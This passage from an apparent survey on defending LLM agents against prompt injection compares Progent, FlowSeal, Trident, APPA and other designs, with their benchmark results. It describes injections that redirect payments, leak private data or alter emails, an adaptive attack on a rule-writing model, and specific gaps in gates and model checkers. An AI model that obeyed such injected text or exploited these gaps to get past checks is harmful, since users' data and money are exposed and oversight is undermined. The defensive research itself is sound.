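Some attacks now succeeded against the prompt-based stack, which supports Yin's view that its earlier score of zero successful attacks depended on the setting. But the gate and sandbox, which had also scored zero, allowed three attacks, compared with 11 for the prompt-based stack. If the defences were equally good, there would be a 5.6% chance of a difference at least that large (two-sided test). In AgentDojo's travel, workspace and Slack tasks, the gate and sandbox did no better than having no defence, within the margin of error. In 16 further cases from another benchmark, JADE, one attack succeeded against the prompt-based stack and none succeeded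 against the gate and sandbox.

All three banking failures were password changes. The gate classed these as high-risk but checked only the recipient, and a password change has no recipient, so the gate allowed it. A similar mistake disabled the check on emails, because the gate looked for a field called "recipient" while AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients". Fail-safe defaults prevent programming mistakes like these. Yin then changed the gate to refuse any high-risk call without a recognised target. The new version stopped the remaining attacks through tools in the travel tasks, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 54.6%.

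Yin describes the password changes as outside the domain in which the guarantee holds. But if the designer discovers the limits of that domain only when an attack succeeds, no failure could ever count against the guarantee. The designer therefore has to state the domain before the test.

Yin wrote the scenarios, the defences and most of the attacks, and did not run CaMeL or PPMF for comparison. The study gives a clear example of two equal scores with different causes, but it is much weaker evidence about how real products compare.

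### A theorem with a model inside it

Many published systems combine a fixed mechanism with a judgement. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) proves a confidentiality theorem for FlowSeal, a defence for assistants that hold private records and deal with other people on their owner's behalf.

Shim and colleagues first showed how a carefully written prompt can fail. The prompt told an assistant to obtain consent whenever someone requested information. When outsiders presented their request as joint work on a shared document, the assistant often failed to recognise it as a request for information, and 52.2% of the sensitive items leaked. The researchers conclude that the model was deciding, within a conversation the attacker controlled, whether its privacy rules applied.

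FlowSeal therefore moves enforcement into software that intercepts every tool call. Anything the assistant writes after reading a protected record inherits a label from that record. The software releases content to a recipient if

the labels permit it **or** a checker calls the content safe.

The checker is another language model. It receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation, and returns a single word. According to the theorem, content derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checker wrongly approves it.

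That exception is large. FlowSeal guarantees by construction that every labelled message to an unknown recipient goes to the checker, provided that the software sees every tool call and recognises the records. But whether the secret stays secret depends on a model's judgement. Shim and colleagues measured the difference by replacing parts of the system and repeating the shared-document attack.

| Version of FlowSeal | Sensitive items leaked | Benign tasks completed |
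|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker approves everything | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker refuses everything | 1.3% | 0% |
| Without the privacy instructions to the assistant | 8.8% | 74.4% |

According to the theorem, there should be no leaks when the checker refuses everything, since it then can't approve anything by mistake. The remaining 1.3% could come from errors by the model that scored the leaks, or from a gap in the interception. Shim and colleagues say the instructions are not critical for security, but the last row shows that leaks rose from 0.5% to 8.8% without them. The assistant probably attempted more leaks, and the checker missed some. Shim and colleagues name paraphrased secrets as the checker's main weakness. They also excluded prompt injection from their threat model, so the tests don't show how the checker handles text written to mislead it.

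Other designs differ on whether such a model belongs in the trusted base. *AgentKernel* includes two model-based classifiers in its trusted base, because their verdicts affect what reaches the agent and what it may do, and states that their resistance to attack is not yet known. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts classifiers outside the trusted base but lets some policies rely on them, for example to decide how sensitive a document is. The fixed enforcement then acts on the verdict whether or not it is correct. A classifier therefore belongs to the trusted base of every claim that depends on its verdict, wherever the designers draw the boundary.

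### Policies written by a model

A model can also write the rules that software enforces. In *Trident* (2026), one model plans without reading raw untrusted text, another reads that text but has no permissions, and a third writes a policy for each task. The policy writer receives the user's request, the tool definitions and a root policy written by a human administrator, but nothing that a stranger could have influenced. Software then verifies that the new policy permits nothing outside the root policy.

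In the paper's example, the root policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three approved suppliers, and the model narrows this to a single payment. If the model left the policy too broad, an injection might cause an extra payment to an approved supplier, but not to anyone else. The root policy's limits hold by construction, but how closely the narrowed policy fits the task depends on the model.

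*Trident* also includes a machine-checked theorem that limits how far an attacker can steer the plan. The software counts, in bits, how much the planner learns from untrusted data. If the budgets are β bits for answers and σ bits for signals that an action succeeded or failed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions, with the other inputs held fixed. In tests on tasks whose next steps depended on what the agent read, typical runs used roughly 24 to 36 bits. Even 24 bits allow nearly 17 million sequences, and one bit is enough to select a harmful action if the policy permits it, so the bound can offer little protection even if the proof is correct. *Trident* credits its results to the hidden text, the policies and user review, because the budgets never took effect.

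Progent lets a model update its policy after reading tool results, which is riskier because injected text can influence the rules. A solver (a program that checks logical conditions) decides whether each update narrows or widens the agent's permissions, and any widening needs approval. Yin therefore credits Progent with a structural guarantee that permissions never grow without approval. *Trident* reports that when every update was approved, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The guarantee held in those runs, but it offered little protection because it depended on whoever gave the approval.

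### Human approval

Software can guarantee that an action waits for a person's answer, but not that the answer is right. When Microsoft cannot sufficiently detect or block a harm, it relies on the user's explicit consent, which it considers potentially very effective.

*Trident* shows that an attack's success can depend on the user. It reports results calculated for a user who grants every request and for one who rejects any request that shows the attacker's action. Real users fall somewhere between the two. On the tasks with data-dependent plans, between 3.4% and 4.8% of attacks succeeded with the user who grants every request, and none succeeded with the other.

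Approval can also weaken a stronger defence. Without approvals, at most 0.1% of attacks succeeded against FIDES in the same tests. When the researchers turned on its approval option and granted every request, the rate rose to between 6.0% and 6.5%. The guarantee proved for FIDES doesn't cover actions that its policy would have refused but a user approved. In *Trident*, an approved action still has to satisfy the root policy, which limits the damage a careless user can do.

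A security proof may not cover attacks that work through the user. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's stored memory, has machine-checked theorems that hold even if the models that read the data are adversarial, but they assume that the attacker controls neither the user's decisions nor the labels on the data. These assumptions are legitimate, but a product that constantly asks the user for approval gives an attacker many chances to make them false.

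### A model that can object but not permit

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives a model a more limited role. It describes software for running agents that can add skills and write their own tools after deployment. An operation goes ahead only if the agent has a right to the resource, the operation falls within any limits set for the task, a fixed policy or a person approves it, and the agent has enough of its budget left. A separate check compares the labels on outgoing data with what the recipient may receive.

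An optional classifier, switched off by default, can examine approval requests. It can block automatic approval or ask for human review. It has no output that means "allow", and it cannot change labels or widen permissions.

The difference from FlowSeal comes down to "and" versus "or". Let *D* be the set of actions that the fixed checks permit and *M* the set that the model considers safe. If an action needs both, the system can carry out only

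*D* ∩ *M*, which always lies within *D*.

If an action needs approval from both the fixed checks and the model, a mistake by the model can block a legitimate action but cannot allow one that the checks forbid. If either approval is enough, the system can carry out every action the model wrongly considers safe. FlowSeal accepts either approval because its labels alone would block too much, as the version with a checker that refused everything showed.

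Even if a model can only veto actions, an attacker could provoke refusals to disrupt the agent's work, or flood a person with requests until they stop reading them. If the model has seen a secret, an outsider might also learn something about it from which actions the model blocks. Noninterference would require controlling that flow of information as well.

Agent libOS still depends on people for some decisions. Human approval cannot replace a missing right to a resource, but it can release sensitive data to certain recipients, and each approval covers one exact transfer. Zhang therefore includes the human operator in the trusted base whenever the system accepts such an approval.

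In a test with 33 scripted tasks, none of the 119 effects that Agent libOS carried out was unauthorised, and it refused none that its rules allowed. A simple wrapper around the tools let through 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. The test shows that the software followed its rules in those cases, but because the plans were scripted, it provides little evidence of how an agent would fare against a determined attacker. Removing one of the approval checks left the unauthorised count at zero, so the test could not show that this check was needed.

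### Which claims hold whatever the model writes?

The published work supports a difference in kind between claims of a guarantee by construction and claims of good behaviour. Because the same product can come with both, the work doesn't support sorting whole products into safe and unsafe.

| Claim | What has to be correct | Depends on a judgement at run time? |
|---|---|---|
| Yin's sandbox runs only calls that fit its schema | The schema check, with no way around it | No |
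| FlowSeal sends labelled messages for unknown recipients to its checker | The interception and the recognition of protected records | No |
| FlowSeal keeps protected records from unauthorised recipients | The same, and the checker's verdicts | Yes |
| *Trident* runs only calls that its root policy allows | The monitor and the tools' descriptions of their data | No |
| *Trident* runs only calls that the user wanted | The same, and the model-written policy and the user's approvals | Yes |
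| The classifier in Agent libOS cannot grant permission | The software around it | No |

A claim with a "no" in the last column can still be false, because the software may have bugs or the assumptions may be wrong. It can also be true but matter little, as with the sandbox, whose guarantee held while attacks succeeded. People also make judgements when they write a policy or decide which sources to trust, but they can do that in advance, with time to review the result and without untrusted text in front of them.

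Products that mix both kinds of defence will remain common because developers have good reasons to build them. Microsoft's guidance for developers, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, recommends using classifiers, models that audit other models, information-flow control and least privilege together, with a person verifying risky actions as the last line of defence. A customer who hears that such a product is "deterministic" still has to ask which of its promised protections would still hold if an attack completely deceived the model.

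## What do guarantees cost, and which tasks do they leave out?

A security score means little without a measure of how much work the agent still completes, because an agent that did nothing would leak no data. People also switch off protection that gets in their way, as some Claude Code users do with permission requests, so a complete defence has to let most legitimate work through.

SPA's label checks stop its agent from finishing over two fifths of the multi-request tasks it could otherwise complete. Progent, which checks tool calls without tracking the data inside them, offers weaker guarantees and might be expected to block fewer tasks. Several outside groups have tested Progent.

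### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a program between an agent and its tools. Each of the program's rules allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the values the agent gives it meet certain conditions. One rule might allow Slack messages only to the user's own account. The program applies the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule covers. The agent then receives an error message and can try another way.

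A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permissions that nobody could have predicted from the request. Before the model reads what the tool returned, it decides whether the rules might need updating. If so, it reads the result and proposes new rules.

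Any widening of the agent's permissions needs approval. This step is difficult because an injection in one of the recent emails would reach the agent as text returned by a tool, just as the legitimate request for new permissions does. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates widened the rules, so approval requests would be rare. Shi and colleagues approved every request in their main tests to simulate a careless user, and Progent still reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness. The initial rules alone reduced it to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from tasks whose needs were clear at the start.

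### An outside test

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three environments and paired each task with every injection for that environment. They tested these pairs without a defence, with Progent, and with Progent under an adaptive attack, and ran the whole study three times. The adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the rules, because the rest of Progent is ordinary software that text can't manipulate.

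The table gives averages over the three runs. The task figures also come from runs under attack.

| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Tasks completed, Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
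| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls for each.

The adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording aimed at the rule-writing model made the injection less forceful towards the agent, so the agent obeyed it less often. They also caution that the model was weak, that the tasks were few, and that they left out the travel environment because the model got stuck in long loops there. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack, written by hand, and did not try one optimised with access to the model's weights or one that stays within the actions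 the rules already allow. They conclude that the result is consistent with checks outside the model being harder to defeat than detectors, but does not establish it. The three runs gave similar figures, so the result is repeatable on these 24 tasks, but it may not hold on others.

The workspace results show most clearly how a defence can make an agent less useful. No attack succeeded there even without a defence, because the small model did not follow the injected instructions and answered the user's question. Progent still halved the number of completed tasks. Part of that loss probably came from using such a small model to write the rules, since Shi and colleagues saw little loss when GPT-4o wrote them. In banking, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks.

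A better rule-writer does not solve the problem on harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent must revise its plan as it goes and follow helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in. Without any attack, a GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of the tasks with no defence and 6.7% with Progent. The model had to write rules for about 30 or 40 tools, and its mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost everything the agent needed. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 55.0% of the tasks, but 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded.

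CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model, which Li and colleagues attribute to its fixed plan. The fixed plan may not fully explain this result, because *AutoDojo* (2026) classes 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request, and a fixed plan should be able to complete some of those. Unsuitable policies may also have contributed, since *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each environment.

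### Narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) respond to this trade-off by recommending that developers give up some generality. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so they ask which useful agents developers can secure now. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Their six patterns follow this principle to different degrees, each by restricting what the agent can do.

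In the **action-selector** pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result, so text in the result cannot redirect it. For example, a shop's chatbot might send a customer a link to their latest order or direct them to the password settings. But the pattern rules out tasks in which the agent must read something and respond to it, such as summarising a web page or answering an email. An assistant that sorts a user's files would lose most of the benefit of using a language model, because the model could not read the files to judge what they are.

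The **plan-then-execute** pattern lets the agent read results only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email that manager. An injection in the calendar cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email. The pattern rules out tasks in which the choice of a later step depends on what an earlier one finds. A database agent, for instance, could not decide to run another query after seeing the results of the first.

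A fixed plan also doesn't fully protect against data theft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to reply to an email with the information its sender requested. The plan has to include a search of the user's mail and a reply to the sender. If the sender is an attacker, an instruction hidden in the email can change what the assistant searches for and puts in the reply, so data can leak even when the assistant follows its plan exactly.

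Willison (2025) calls limiting agents in this way an unpopular trade-off, but says the paper is more credible for accepting it. Researchers disagree about how much useful work the limits exclude. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data, but Narisetty and colleagues say that many real tasks require a model to act on untrusted content.

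Benchmarks cannot settle how many tasks guarantees leave out in practice, because their designers choose the mix of tasks. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan, which helps explain why fixed plans score so well on that benchmark. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of those six. In the test suite for *SPIDES* (2026), a defence for browser agents, 15 of 56 tasks required an action that depended on data read during the task.

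### When a stranger's email should decide

A defence that stops untrusted text from influencing an agent's actions also blocks tasks that depend on that influence. For example, a user might ask an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The email is untrusted because it comes from someone else, but the user wants it to determine what the agent does.

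*Trident* sorts requests by how much of the task they leave to the content the agent reads. A request to tell Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late specifies the whole task. With "Do what Jane's email says", the task depends entirely on the email, and no policy can always separate what the user wanted from what an attacker added, because the request contains nothing to judge the email against. Most interesting cases fall between these, such as a request to deal with a caterer's email about a team event and pay the invoice from the team's account.

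In that case, *Trident* fixes the form of the permission before any model reads the email. A template allows one payment of up to $5,000, to an account that must come from the company's own supplier records. The email can determine which approved supplier to pay and how much, but not the account number, so an injection announcing new bank details has no effect. An inflated invoice under the limit could still get through. On *Trident*'s own benchmark of 45 tasks that require reading untrusted data, the system completed between 54% and 74% under attack, depending on the model.

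The meeting request is easier because less is at stake. An isolated model can answer yes or no when asked whether the email requests a meeting, as in FIDES, and the calendar entry can take its date and title from the email. If the sender lied, the user gets a false calendar entry. Tasks like these can be made reasonably safe when trusted records supply the dangerous details, or when the worst result is tolerable.

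Some tasks meet neither condition. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which the agent must ask a colleague how to change the default text editor and then make the change. The agent may be able to confirm who replied, but not whether the advice is sound. The paper acknowledges that this prevents some tasks in its test sets from being completed with safety guarantees. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) gives a broader example, a request to read incoming emails and complete every action item. Its design requires every operation the agent might perform to come from the user's request and a trusted website interface, but here the operations would have to come from the emails.

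Defences usually handle doubtful cases by asking the user, as CaMeL and RTBAS do. This helps when the doubt is about what the user wants, since only the user knows that, but much less when it is about whether a document is genuine, because the user may have no evidence beyond the document itself. *Trident* accepts that users may have to verify a document's claims before approving an action, which means doing part of the agent's task themselves.

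Narisetty and colleagues also object that an attacker can deceive the person who answers such requests, and that the requests cause approval fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a careful user could miss data hidden in a draft email, and that checking a draft is harder when the assistant works by voice. Progent stopped every attack when a reviewer approved the rules, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject a malicious recipient. Nobody has given a principled account of which of these tasks can be secured, and Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem they identify.

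### What a check on actions misses

A check can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong decision if the data was labelled wrongly at the source. To label data, software has to decide which header, passage or other agent each piece of text came from. In an example from *Trident*, an agent finds an email by searching for words in its text, then reads the sender's address. The address looks like trusted data because the mail server reliably records who sent each message. But an attacker can write an email that matches the search, and so influence whose address the agent gets. A system that always trusted the sender field would let the attacker choose a "trusted" recipient. *Trident* therefore treats the address as untrusted until it has accounted for that influence.

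Policies can be wrong as well. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends heavily on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. The model-written rules were too strict in *AgentDyn* and sometimes too loose on another benchmark, ASB, where 3.9% of attacks succeeded. Most of the failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues removed these failures with hand-written rules, which drew on human knowledge that the model did not have.

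Even correct rules cannot prevent harm done through actions that the task requires. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different hotel, arguing that someone who controls a hotel's description could mislead a person just as easily. Their argument is reasonable, but their 1.0% attack success rate does not cover these attacks.

Finally, an injection may not need any forbidden action. A poisoned document can make an agent write a false summary, and neither CaMeL nor Progent tries to prevent this. Qu and colleagues call this problem judgment integrity, and nobody has a complete defence against it. It also matters for data theft, because an answer can carry data out when software displays it, as in EchoLeak, and a false answer might persuade users to send the data themselves.

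### APPA: continuing after a refusal

Under label checks, one untrusted web page can disqualify an agent from every trusted action for the rest of a session. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that further reading can never lift such a restriction. Their system keeps the check but tells the agent which permitted ways forward remain:

- It can complete a missing prerequisite, such as recording a legal clearance before sending contract terms to a client.
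- It can obtain approval for that exact call from a designated authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.
- It can pass the data through an approved transformation, such as one that removes personal details.
- It can do the risky reading in a temporary branch of the conversation.

A branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its current label. Suppose a support agent has to read a public issue report and then update an internal database. Before the branch opens the report, the main agent fixes the form of the answer, for example a ticket number plus a severity and a component chosen from lists. The answer cannot include free text. The branch reads the report and returns only those values, and the system discards the rest of its transcript. If the policy accepts the values as trusted, the main agent can still update the database. The system keeps a record of anything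 the branch did to the outside world, so the agent cannot hide an email by abandoning the branch that sent it.

APPA also checks a call against the label that the call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in a single step. Suppose the agent's current data may go to {internal, external} readers and the file only to {internal} readers. The combined label is

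{internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal},

so APPA refuses an external recipient before the tool reads the file. A check against the current label alone would have let the call through. Because a tool may return something other than what it declared, APPA checks the result again before the model sees it.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a call that breaks the release rules can proceed only if an authority approves that exact call. The approval changes no labels and cannot authorise a later call, and nothing the model writes can forge it or extend the authority's powers. These proofs assume that tools declare their behaviour accurately and that the approved transformations work. They state that this is not noninterference in general, the property proved for LLMbda. Their guarantee is that someone or something with the authority approved each exception, not that the approval was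 wise.

APPA was tested with three models on 24 tasks from the existing AgentThreatBench benchmark and on 20 office scenarios created for the study, called Bench-Corp. The 6,600 runs included comparison systems and unprotected versions. In half of the runs, the agent's instructions encouraged it to take shortcuts and follow commands embedded in data, which is a good test of a guarantee that should not depend on the model's behaviour. The table pools the results across models and instructions.

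| Benchmark | Version | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | Unprotected agent | 90.0% | 32.6% |
| AgentThreatBench | APPA | 70.8% | 0% |
| Bench-Corp | APPA without its guards | 91.0% | 32.8% |
| Bench-Corp | APPA | 89.2% | 0% |

The most informative test removed the system's recovery routes (branches and suggested remedies) but kept its checks. On Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88.0% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without suggested remedies. The recovery routes more than doubled the completion rate, and no attack succeeded in any version.

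APPA reduced task completion by under two percentage points on Bench-Corp, but that figure is probably optimistic because Kravchenko and colleagues designed the scenarios to exercise APPA's own mechanisms. On the outside benchmark the reduction was about 19 points, although some of those failures were correct answers that lacked an exact phrase the scoring software required. The 1,320 protected runs without a successful attack repeat only 44 task designs, and the attacks were not revised to defeat APPA. FIDES completed far fewer Bench-Corp tasks and let some attacks through, but this shows little about FIDES itself because its policies, which Kravchenko and colleagues wrote, lacked several rules that the scenarios needed.

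APPA does not remove the difficulty of acting on information from strangers. A fixed answer format limits what a branch can return, but a hostile issue report can still make the branch return the wrong severity. Kravchenko and colleagues let whoever deploys the system decide whether such a value counts as trusted. That person can decide without time pressure, but must do so before seeing the report.
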